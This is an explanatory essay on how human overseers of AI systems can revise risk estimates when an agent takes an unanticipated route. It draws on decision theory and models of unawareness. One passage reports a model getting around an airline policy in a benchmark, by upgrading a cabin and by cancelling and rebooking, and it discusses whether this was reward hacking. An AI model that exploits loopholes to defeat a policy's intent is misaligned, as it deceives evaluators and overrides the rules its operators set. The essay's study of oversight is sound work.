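# How an overseer should revise beliefs when an AI reveals options nobody anticipated

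## Why an unforeseen option is a problem for ordinary updating

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not thought of before. This differs from learning that something is true. A doctor who reads a blood test learns which of the illnesses she was considering is more likely. If she instead hears for the first time of another illness with the same symptoms, she learns that her list was too short, but nothing yet about her patient. Probability theory has a standard rule for revising beliefs in the first case but no agreed rule for the second. People who test or supervise AI systems often face the second case, because they judge a system's risks from a list of things it might do, and the system sometimes does something that is not on the list.

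Here, an overseer is such a person or a body that does the same job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Its examples of overseers include a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report, a designer who watches for a slow decline over many cases, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. All of them compare what the system does with something people settled beforehand, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard, and the list is used in that comparison.

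### The rule and what it needs

Suppose an overseer is in charge of a database agent, an AI system that merges duplicate customer records overnight. The overseer has logs of 300 runs. In 270 of them, the agent finished the job and left the data intact (a safe pass). In 24, it broke down and raised an error that staff could see (a visible failure). In the other 6, it seemed to finish normally but had destroyed records (a harm). With no other evidence, the overseer uses these frequencies as credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, for the next run. The credences are 0.90 for a safe pass, 0.08 for a visible failure, and 0.02 for a harm, which is the risk estimate. The three outcomes make up the overseer's state space, the set of mutually exclusive possibilities that the overseer takes into account.

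When new information arrives, the standard rule is conditionalisation. After learning E, and nothing more than E, the new credence in any proposition A should equal the old credence in A given E:

new P(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

Suppose the night passes with no error message. That rules out a visible failure, so E covers the two remaining outcomes and has probability 0.92. The credence in a safe pass rises to 0.90/0.92, about 0.978, and the credence in a harm rises to 0.02/0.92, about 0.022. A safe pass is still 45 times as probable as a harm. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson divide the rule into two parts. One becomes certain of what one has learned, and one's credences conditional on it stay the same, which is why the ratio does not change. The rule is conservative in that it changes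 credences only as the evidence requires.

On run 301 the agent finishes the job by a route, N, that nobody had thought of. Instead of merging the records in place, it builds a fresh copy of the table from a backup and swaps the copy in. To conditionalise on N the overseer needs a value for P(N), but there isn't one, because the overseer never considered the route. A value of zero would mean that the overseer had considered N and ruled it out, and the formula would still fail because it would require dividing by zero. The three old credences add up to 1, so the overseer was in effect certain that the run would end in one of three ways, but only because no other ways were listed. Steele and Stefánsson say that ordinary learning constrains a person's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth revises the space itself.

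### An improbable move and an unlisted one

Many surprises from AI systems do not cause this problem. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Professional commentators first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help the program. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

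That probability is small, but it can be calculated because the rules of Go fix which moves are legal. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that DeepMind trained on 30 million positions to predict the moves of human experts. Its last layer produces a probability for every legal move. A spectator who had never considered that point on the board could still have consulted a complete list of legal moves.

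Conditionalisation handles this sort of surprise well. Suppose a spectator is 99% sure that AlphaGo plays like a strong human, in which case the chance of such a move is 1 in 10,000. The spectator gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that it plays well in ways humans avoid, in which case the chance is, say, 1 in 100. (The 1 in 10,000 comes from Google; the other figures are illustrative.) Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of the move gives 0.000099 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so conditionalising on one move takes the spectator from near certainty to about even odds.

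*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), which tests AI agents on customer service with simulated customers, provides a contrast. In its airline section, the agent must follow a written policy that bars customers from changing flights on a basic economy ticket, so the agent was expected to refuse such requests. But the policy also allows any passenger, including those in basic economy, to change cabin, and allows passengers in other cabins to change flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) reports that the new model upgraded the customer's cabin first and then changed the flights. The test scored this as a failure because, according to Anthropic, nobody had anticipated the solution.

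Anthropic reports another route in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies its release), in which the model would cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that neither step counted as a modification. The test's designers had not considered either route, even as an unlikely one. Every run still had to be scored as a success or a failure, and these were scored as failures. An overseer's log can go wrong in the same way. If its form has only three boxes, someone will put run 301 in one of them, and anyone who later conditionalises on the log will be using a false record.

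The error can be large enough to matter. On the original airline section, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a ten-point difference that did not show up on the original test. The corrections also fixed other faults in how tasks were set up and graded, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the loopholes.

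After adding an unforeseen option to the list, an overseer must still decide how to classify it, and the accounts of the cabin upgrade differ. The announcement calls it legitimate but grants that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming the rules or the objective in unintended ways. The system card is less approving and describes the upgrade as a path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic sent its fixes to Sierra, the company behind the test, which says it has since built in corrections from users. Even so, *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the next release, τ³-bench, gave opposite answers to two airline tasks that depend on the same clause, allowing the workaround in one and requiring the agent to refuse it in the other.

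### Expansion and refinement

A list of possibilities can be too short or too coarse. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both problems with a person deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one. At first she considers two possibilities: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. Then she realises that the owner might sell, which is incompatible with both. This is expansion, awareness growth that adds a possibility outside all the old ones. Later she hears talk of higher interest rates, which would matter if she bought. She now splits "she buys and the rent rises" into one possibility with higher interest rates and one without. This is refinement, awareness growth that divides old possibilities into more specific ones.

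Which of these N is depends on what the overseer meant by the old labels. If "safe pass" meant "the agent merged the records in place and the data are intact", and the other two labels carried the same tacit condition, then N falls outside all three and is an expansion. If "safe pass" meant only "the job is done and the data are intact", then N already fell within the old categories and is a refinement, and some of the 270 passes may have been N without anyone noticing. *Beyond Uncertainty* describes the same ambiguity in the case of a conservationist who plans to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, then realises that the moth might eat native plants too. Her awareness expands if she had tacitly assumed that it would not, and is refined if she had never considered the question. People rarely write such assumptions down, so an overseer may have to decide after the event which kind of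 gap it was. We will assume that the database overseer's labels carried the tacit condition, which makes N an expansion.

The AI case is simpler than it looks because N is an option for the agent, not the overseer. For the overseer, N is one more way the next run might go, so it falls among the states and outcomes that Steele and Stefánsson's theory covers. They mostly leave aside people who are unaware of some of their own options, because they consider unawareness of states and outcomes difficult enough.

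### What the overseer receives along with the idea

Becoming aware of an option is a separate event from getting evidence about it, though the two often happen together. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* illustrates the difference with someone guessing the politics of a friend, Jan. The guesser starts with credences of 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. Learning that she is not a conservative is evidence, and conditionalisation changes the credences to 3/5, 2/5 and 0. If the guesser instead acquires the concept "leftist" without being told anything about Jan, they need a credence for a fourth possibility and may have to lower their credences in the other three.

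If a colleague had sketched route N on a whiteboard, the overseer would have become aware of the route but had no evidence that the agent would ever take it. From run 301, the overseer learns both that N exists and that this agent took it at least once on this job.

It is tempting to let the evidence do everything and give N its share of the log, 1 run in 301, or about 0.003. But the overseer sorted the first 300 runs under three headings, and nobody was checking them for N. A single sighting is also thin ground for a rate, particularly if the agent has only just hit on the route and may now prefer it. Above all, the log has almost nothing on how often N does damage, and the risk estimate depends on that. With N on the list, the estimate has two parts:

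risk = P(harm by the documented procedure) + P(N) × P(harm | N).

If N occurred in 5% of future runs and destroyed records in half of those, it alone would contribute 0.025, more than the entire old estimate. If N caused no damage and only replaced runs that sometimes cause damage, the estimate should fall.

Whether a surprise calls for more than conditionalisation also doesn't depend on whether anyone expected news. Steele and Stefánsson classify feedback from the world by whether the person planned to learn something at that point and, independently, by whether the content was already among her possibilities. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the database overseer.

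| | Familiar content | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Conditionalisation. The overseer opens the morning report and finds a visible failure. | Planned awareness growth. The overseer hires outside testers to look for routes that nobody has listed. |
| **Unplanned** | Conditionalisation. A customer rings up out of the blue to say that her records are gone. | Unplanned awareness growth. Run 301. |

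The customer's call is a shock, but the overseer had already listed harm as a possibility, so the rule applies. The case of the outside testers is odd because the overseer expects to learn of something new but cannot say what. Some would call that expectation incoherent, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can prepare for awareness growth in a general way, even though they cannot plan for the particular thing they will become aware of.

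### The question and four answers

After run 301 the overseer must assign credences to four outcomes instead of three, and replace the 0.02 with a new figure. The overseer must also decide how the old credences, the 300 logged runs and the surprise itself should affect the new credences. Pettigrew doubts that rationality requires much here, and argues that it constrains the response to awareness growth far less tightly than the response to new evidence. The overseer still has to write down a number, and there are four main positions on how to reach it.

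The first position is to keep the old odds and make room for N by shrinking the probabilities of the three old outcomes in proportion, so a safe pass remains 45 times as probable as a harm by the documented procedure. The second is to reserve some probability in advance for "something not on my list" and draw on that reserve when N appears. The third is to rebuild the prior by asking what one would have believed if N had been on the list from the start, and then reassess all 300 runs with that prior. The fourth is to treat N's appearance as evidence about how much is still missing from the list.

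## How unawareness is modelled

Before run 301, the overseer had never thought of route N and so assigned it no probability, not even zero. Using zero might seem simpler, since it would leave ordinary probability theory intact, but it would imply that the overseer had ruled N out and must give probability 1 to the agent not taking it.

An overseer who is certain that N won't happen would make different choices from one who is unaware of N. Suppose N is the agent swapping in a rebuilt table, and a supplier offers a warranty whose fine print has one clause that pays £10,000 if N happens and another that pays £10,000 if it doesn't. The certain overseer ignores the first clause and values the second as £10,000 in cash. The unaware overseer, who hasn't read the fine print, gives no weight to either. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) uses this pattern to define unawareness: a person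 is unaware of an event if her choices don't depend on what she would get if it happened or on what she would get if it didn't. No probability function can reproduce this pattern, because the event and its negation would both need probability zero, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

### Why an ordinary state space leaves no room for it

The problem also arises in models without probabilities. Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that such models allow unawareness only in trivial forms. In one of their examples, a person is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway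 she wants. She doesn't know about the rule, but it would be absurd to say she knows that she doesn't know.

Earlier models tried to capture this by letting people overlook their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show what goes wrong. A dog barks at human intruders, a cat howls at canine ones, and one night neither makes a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't make this inference and still considers three states possible: a man came, a dog came, or nobody did. He doesn't know that a man came. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he still considers it possible that a man came, and in that state the dog barked and he does know.

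This model does not consistently represent Watson as unaware of the human intruder. He is unaware of the intruder only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of the intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event in the model. Because Watson is aware of the second, he is also aware of the first, and therefore of the intruder.

The theorem rests on four conditions:

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it holds, and does not know that she does not know.
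- KU introspection: nobody knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: everyone knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it will rain or it won't".

Each looks harmless. Now suppose that in some state the homeowner is unaware of the driveway rule.

1. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of being unaware of the rule.
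2. Plausibility applies to this further unawareness too, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the rule.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of the rule. The sentence "she does not know that she is unaware of the rule" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, she knows that sentence. This contradicts step 2.

So there is no state in which she is unaware of the rule, or of anything else. In symbols, let S be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which she knows E, and U(E) the states in which she is unaware of E. Then

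U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. If it is replaced with monotonicity, the condition that anyone who knows E also knows whatever E implies, then someone who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. An even milder condition is that people know trivial truths about things they are aware of, for example that if the driveway is illegal then it is illegal. Under that condition, someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

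Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. One is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The other is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, a person who knows one must know the other, and a person who is aware of one must be aware of the other. They also point out that the states serve as both the modeller's description of the world and the person's own. A person who has never thought of the driveway rule should not have states that mention it.

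Some critics think the standard model can survive. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, note that the theorem requires its conditions to hold in every state, including states included only to describe what somebody considers possible. In their three-state model, the conditions hold in the state representing the actual situation, yet the person there is unaware of something. But they also prove a new impossibility result whose conditions need to hold only in that state. It assumes that anyone aware of a claim is aware of its negation, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B.

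They avoid this problem by distinguishing attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it, and arguing that two of these three kinds of awareness break the rule about "A and B". The rule is hard to give up for an overseer's list, because someone who has in mind "the agent swaps the table and the records survive" has the swap in mind.

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) objects to necessitation instead. He argues that any real unawareness already violates it, so the condition cannot be used to refute the standard model. This objection is weaker against the milder condition, which concerns only things the person is aware of.

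### Separate lists and separate spaces

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern had found a way around the theorem before anyone proved it. Their paper *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) starts from the idea that people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. In their logic, which they set out in full in 1987, each state includes a list for each person of the sentences she is aware of. A person implicitly believes or knows a sentence if it is true in all the states she considers possible. She explicitly believes or knows it if it is also on her list.

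The sentences "the agent will swap the table or it won't" and "the agent will finish the job or it won't" are both true in every state, so the overseer implicitly knew both before run 301. But the overseer explicitly knew only the second, because only that one was on its list. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that sentences true in the same states are interchangeable.

The lists can contain any sentences. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests that they could be used to model the effect of the order of search engine results, since a person could be aware of "A and B" but not of "B and A". The weak point is implicit knowledge, which Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) compares to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Some writers take implicit knowledge to mean what a person would know if she became aware of the matter,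 but becoming aware may also change her information, as it did for the overseer on run 301.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives each vocabulary its own state space. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off the price but not of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. Two poorer spaces have two states each, one mentioning only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The poorest space has a single state that mentions neither. A projection links each state to its counterpart in a poorer space by deleting whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

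In each of the four full states, the owner considers possible only states in the lawsuit-only space. That space has no description of the innovation, so the innovation is neither true nor false there. The model thus drops the assumption that every statement has a truth value in every state, which allows all four conditions of the theorem to hold alongside real unawareness. The model can also represent what people think about each other. In every state of the lawsuit-only space, the buyer considers possible only what is in the bottom space, so the owner knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit.

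This approach has an advantage over awareness lists because it makes each person's outlook a self-contained part of the model. If the buyer saw a diagram of the awareness lists, she would learn about the lawsuit. But Halpern and Rêgo showed, in a result Schipper reviews, that the two approaches can describe the same situations as long as being aware of a sentence amounts to being aware of its basic parts.

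### Possibilities built from what one person has in mind

A model of a single reasoner may be enough for an overseer revising a risk estimate. Steele and Stefánsson model one reasoner whose awareness grows. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she lacks the concept or because she is absent-minded.

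The model starts with the basic propositions the person has in mind. A possibility is a way of assigning true or false to each one, and the person discards the combinations she considers inconsistent. For the database overseer, the basic propositions might be "safe pass", "visible failure" and "harm". There are eight ways to assign true or false to these, but the overseer thinks exactly one must be true, which leaves three possibilities.

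If the overseer adds N as a fourth proposition, incompatible with the other three, there are 16 assignments of true and false, and four of them are possibilities. The three old possibilities remain, and each possibility still has exactly one true proposition. Steele and Stefánsson define expansion as growth that adds possibilities without making any of them longer, where a possibility's length is the number of propositions true in it.

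Suppose instead that the old labels left the method open, and the overseer adds two propositions, "merged in place" and "swapped the table", exactly one of which must be true. Of the 32 assignments, six are now consistent, and each of those six makes two propositions true. "Safe pass" has split into "safe pass, merged in place" and "safe pass, swapped the table". This is refinement, because more detailed possibilities have replaced all the old ones.

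Philosophers more often treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be. But if someone is certain that the truth lies in the set of all possible worlds, no possibility remains outside it for them to discover. The model can then represent expansion only if the modeller adds a catch-all for everything the person cannot describe. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this by building the possibilities from the person's own propositions. Their version covers gains in awareness but not forgetting.

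### States built from acts and consequences

Unlike these models, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start with the acts that a decision maker considers available and the consequences that she thinks they could have. For an overseer, the acts might be letting a system run, restricting it or giving the job to somebody else. A state specifies the consequence that each act would have, including the acts she doesn't choose, so n acts and m consequences give mⁿ states.

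Suppose the overseer can let the agent merge the records in place or can leave the job to staff. Either way, the records end up intact or lost. Two acts and two consequences give four states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit the in-place merge | intact | lost | intact | lost |
| Leave the job to staff | intact | intact | lost | lost |

In state 2, the agent would destroy records that staff would have kept safe, and in state 3 the reverse is true. If the overseer knew which state was the actual one, they would have nothing left to learn about the decision as they currently see it.

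Now the overseer discovers a third act, which is to let the agent rebuild the table and swap it in. Each of the three acts can lead to either of the same two consequences as before, so there are 2³ = 8 states.

| Act | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit the in-place merge | intact | intact | lost | lost | intact | intact | lost | lost |
| Leave the job to staff | intact | intact | intact | intact | lost | lost | lost | lost |
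| Permit the table swap | intact | lost | intact | lost | intact | lost | intact | lost |

Each old state has split in two, according to what the swap would do. The old state 1 is now an event containing states 1a and 1b. This is called refinement. The four old states, taken as events, still cover everything that could happen.

A new kind of harm changes the list in another way. Go back to two acts, and suppose the overseer learns that a merge can leave every record in place but show one customer's details to another. With this leak as a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states. Four are the old ones, unchanged. In the other five, at least one act causes a leak:

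- The agent's merge causes a leak, and staff would keep the records intact.
- The agent's merge causes a leak, and staff would lose records.
- Staff would cause a leak, and the agent's merge keeps the records intact.
- Staff would cause a leak, and the agent's merge loses records.
- Both would cause a leak.

This is expansion, since no old state contains any of the five.

New methods and new harms differ mainly in how they affect the overseer's old credences. After discovering a new method, the overseer can keep the total credence in each old state and divide it among the things the method might do. After discovering a new harm, the old credences still add up to 1 but no longer cover every possibility, so the overseer must either take some credence from them or give the new harm none. The overseer must also ask whether each act on the list, including the one that seemed safe, could cause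 the new harm, whereas a new method raises questions only about its own effects. Karni and Vierø's rule, the first of the four positions, preserves the odds between the old states in both cases.

The number of states also grows very differently depending on whether an act or a consequence is added. An overseer with ten acts and two consequences has 1,024 states. Adding an eleventh act makes it 2,048, while adding a third consequence instead makes it 59,049. A higher count doesn't make the new combinations probable, and the overseer may think nearly all of them are absurd. Going through them one by one would still take a great deal of work.

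History has examples of both new consequences and new acts. Karni and Vierø give Columbus's voyage as an example of the first. He could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent he had no idea existed. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new act. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and physicists had found another way to produce them.

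Discovering a link between a known act and a known consequence is a separate case. It adds no new act or consequence, so, unlike other discoveries, it can be modelled by giving some states probability zero beforehand. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The act and the disease were both familiar, but nobody had connected them. In the same way, the database overseer may be certain that staff never lose records, and so give states 3 and 4 probability zero. If staff then lost records by accident, the overseer would have to take those two states seriously, but there would still be four states.

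Run 301 could be modelled as revealing either a new act or a new consequence, depending on what the overseer controls and how the overseer describes the results. If the overseer can permit or forbid each route, N is a new act. If the overseer can only choose whether to let the agent run, there is one act to consider, and its states are its consequences. The three outcomes on the original list are three such states, and N adds a fourth because their labels tacitly assumed the in-place merge. But if the labels described only the condition of the data, N would add neither an act nor a consequence. The model would still have three states and would not represent the new and possibly dangerous route.

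### Knowing that something is missing

| Model | More than one person's awareness | The person's own acts | Knowing that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness lists | Yes | Not in the basic model | Only with an addition to the logic |
| Ordered state spaces | Yes | Not in the basic model | Not in the basic model |
| Truth assignments | No | As propositions like any others | Only with a placeholder proposition |
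| Acts and consequences | No | Yes, the states depend on them | Only with a placeholder consequence |

The last column matters after a surprise, because an overseer who missed N may well suspect that there are other routes nobody has thought of. KU introspection allows this suspicion, since it only prevents people from knowing that they are unaware of a particular thing. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) gives the example of a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help and that he himself is unaware of, but he can't name one.

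Fagin and Halpern's original logic could not express knowing that one is unaware of something, so Halpern and Rêgo added the phrase "there is some sentence such that". In the extended logic, "I know that there is some sentence of which I am unaware" can be true even though there is no particular sentence that I know I am unaware of. With this addition, however, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula is valid. The extended logic also gives the overseer no probability for the missing routes. In 2017, Karni and Vierø added to their model a placeholder that can have a probability.

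Being surprised does not by itself give a modelled agent this kind of doubt. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents who experiment to learn what causes what. In the basic model, an agent can abandon her beliefs after repeated surprises and still act as if her latest ones were complete. The paper then adds an agent who allows for an outcome she cannot yet describe. That prospect appeals to her only when the outcomes she knows about have a low expected payoff, so if they look good enough, she too acts as if her beliefs were complete.

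## First position: keep the old odds

Before run 301, the database overseer thought a safe pass 45 times as probable as a harm. The run adds a fourth outcome, N, to the list, but it isn't obvious why that should change how the first three compare. The first position turns this thought into a rule. Whatever credence N receives comes out of the old outcomes in proportion to their size, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism. If P stands for the credences before awareness grew and P+ for the credences afterwards, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that were already on the list with credences above zero,

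P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B).

Suppose the overseer gives N a credence of 0.10. The other three outcomes must now share 0.90, so each shrinks by a tenth. A safe pass falls from 0.90 to 0.81, a visible failure from 0.08 to 0.072, and a harm by the documented procedure from 0.02 to 0.018. The rule gets its name because conditionalisation undoes the change. If the overseer learned that the next run would not use N, dividing the three new figures by 0.90 would give back the old ones.

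The rule can't apply to claims that contain "not". "Safe pass" and "not a safe pass" are incompatible, and their old odds were 9 to 1. N is not a safe pass in the overseer's sense, so the two claims still cover every outcome, and keeping their odds would hold the probability of a safe pass at 0.90. The same reasoning would hold the other two outcomes at 0.08 and 0.02, which leaves nothing for N. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* therefore states the rule only for basic propositions, which are simple claims without "not", "and" or "or".

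### Why keep them

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. For example, one ticket pays £100 if the next run is a safe pass, and another pays £4,500 if it is a harm. At the old credences each is worth £90 on average, so an overseer who cares only about average winnings is indifferent between them. Then the overseer learns of N. Neither ticket pays anything if the agent uses N, so they still differ only in what they pay on the old outcomes. Karni and Vierø's axiom of awareness consistency therefore requires the overseer to stay indifferent. So 100 × P+(safe pass) must equal 4,500 × P+(harm), and the odds of a safe pass to a harm are still 45 to 1.

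They liken the axiom to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two acts should not depend on what the acts have in common. A parallel axiom for new methods keeps the odds between the old states the same after each state has split.

Philosophers arrived at the rule from conditionalisation, which changes only the beliefs that new evidence bears on. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), applies the same idea to awareness growth. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in cold and cloudy weather, then realises that the day might also be humid or dry. She should keep the total at 0.2 and divide it between the humid and dry cases. If she instead thinks of mist, a possibility she had left out, she should shrink her old credences but keep their proportions. Wenmackers and Romeijn reached the same rule in 2016 for scientists who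 add a new theory to a set of rivals.

These arguments work for anyone who already thinks the discovery is irrelevant to the old comparison. But an overseer who took N as a sign that the agent cuts corners would now prefer the ticket that pays if a harm occurs. That preference would violate the axiom, yet it doesn't seem irrational.

A little doubt about the old credences can also change the odds. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, imagines someone who has several priors in mind and acts on the one she trusts most. Say she has 90% confidence in a prior on which two possibilities are equally likely and 10% in one on which the first is twice as likely as the second. She then becomes aware of new possibilities and has to extend each prior to cover them. She can think of ten ways to extend the first prior that keep its old odds, and she splits her 90% equally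 among them, so each gets 9%. She can think of only one way to extend the second, so that extension gets the full 10% and becomes the one she trusts most. The odds she acts on change from 1:1 to 2:1, even though each extension followed the rule of keeping its prior's old odds.

Her odds jump because she acts on a single winning prior. If she averaged the priors instead, the odds would not move. Schipper expects the rule's most important uses to be still to come, because it lets economists compare how contracts and other mechanisms work at different levels of awareness. That is a good reason to use the rule in a model, but a weak reason to rely on it for decisions about a database.

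### What the rule leaves open

If N has a probability of 0.10, the old procedure contributes 0.018 to the risk estimate. If N destroys records one time in five, it adds 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, bringing the total to 3.8%, nearly twice the old estimate. But the rule doesn't determine either the 0.10 or the 0.20. Every figure in the table below keeps the old odds.

| Credence in N | N never does harm | Harm one time in five | Harm one time in two |
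|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98% | 2.18% | 2.48% |
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 16.4% |

Karni and Vierø concede that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events, but they deny that this is a serious limitation. They point out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not specify a starting prior either, only how to update it. The comparison is logically fair, but an ordinary Bayesian has to find a prior only once, while an overseer who follows this rule needs a new probability from outside the rule after every surprise. The old estimate of 0.02 was based on 300 runs, and the new one may have no comparable data to support it.

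Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that determines more of the new credences. Act independence means that the result of one act gives no information about what another act would have led to, as with two unconnected slot machines. In the earlier example, the overseer chose between the in-place merge and staff, then discovered the table swap. Suppose the overseer's old credence was 0.02 that the merge would lose the records and staff would keep them. If the swap loses records one time in five, act independence assigns a fifth of that credence, 0.004, to the case where both the merge and the swap would lose them, and the other 0.016 to the case where only the merge would.

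Without independence, the overseer also needs the correlation between the old state and a loss by the swap. Chakravarty and colleagues give the formula for a new act. If δ is the probability that the new act has a given result, p the credence in the old state and ρ the correlation, then the credence in both together is

δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

If δ is 0.2, p is 0.02 and the correlation is only 0.1, the credence that both routes fail while staff would succeed is 0.0096, more than double the earlier figure. This matters to an overseer who meant to keep the merge as a fallback for the swap.

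A new kind of harm requires more estimates, because several acts may cause it. The overseer might put the chance of leaking customers' details at 5% for the agent and 1% for staff. Under act independence, the four old states together keep 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of the credence, in their old proportions. The chance that both would leak is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Without independence, the overseer has to estimate that joint chance separately, along with further correlations.

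Chakravarty and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds depends on the acts. Fracking for gas and importing it by ship probably go wrong for unrelated reasons. The HIV risks from sharing needles and from having unprotected sex are related, because both depend on how common the virus is. Two routes that the same AI agent takes through the same database look more like the HIV example, because they share permissions, backups and any misunderstanding the agent has.

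The theorems also assume that the discovery teaches the decision maker the new act's chance of each result, so the overseer has to supply the one-in-five figure. If the overseer's only act is to let the agent run, the independence assumption adds nothing to the old rule, because there is no second act.

### When a discovery rules something out

The original rule assumes that everything on the old list remains possible, but discoveries often rule some of it out. Michelson and Morley, for example, looked for a difference in the speed of light in perpendicular directions, which would have indicated motion through the aether then thought to fill space. They found no difference. Karni and Vierø, in a 2020 paper with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, revise the rule to allow for such discoveries.

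Their main example is an injured athlete. He thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he will have to wait until next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, rehabilitation will keep him out next month, and he may never compete again. The discovery rules out one consequence he had considered and adds one he hadn't. Under the revised rule, only possibilities that survive the discovery keep their odds relative to each other. Just one of the athlete's old possibilities survives, so the rule has no odds to preserve.

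The database overseer could be in a similar position. Suppose the agent swaps the table whenever a merge starts to go wrong, so visible failures no longer occur. If N covers exactly the runs that would have failed visibly, its credence is 0.08. The credence in a safe pass stays at 0.90 and in a harm at 0.02, so the ratio between them is still 45 to 1. All of N's credence comes from one old outcome, which the original rule would not have allowed.

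Suppose instead that the agent rescues most but not all of its failing merges, so that the probability of a visible failure falls to 0.01. The revised rule forbids this change because it only lets a possibility drop to zero or keep its odds. Karni and his co-authors defend this restriction by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support one, never prove it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why evidence that weakens a hypothesis without falsifying it should leave its odds unchanged, and most of what an overseer learns about an AI system is evidence of this kind.

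### Discoveries that favour one old possibility over another

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to a comparison between old ones. They give three cases. In the first, nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of special relativity but had views on whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Einstein's theory changed their relative confidence in the two answers. This may be the least clear-cut of the three cases, because the physicists also came to accept the theory, which involves ordinary evidence as well as awareness of a new possibility.

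The second example has no such complication. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend remarks that they might be planning your birthday party. You have learned nothing more about the visit, but an affair now seems less likely relative to their being warm friends, because a party would explain both the visit and the lie, and none of the innocent explanations you had considered did.

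In the third case, a refinement, you are wondering whether your local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy tonight, and whether it is in French or German. Then you realize that the language could be easy or hard to follow. You think the owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you began at even odds between a thriller and a comedy. If you now put the chance of easy language at 80%, and the chance of a thriller at 70% with easy language and 30% with hard, the probability of a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The odds have shifted from 1:1 to about 5:3 without any news about the film.

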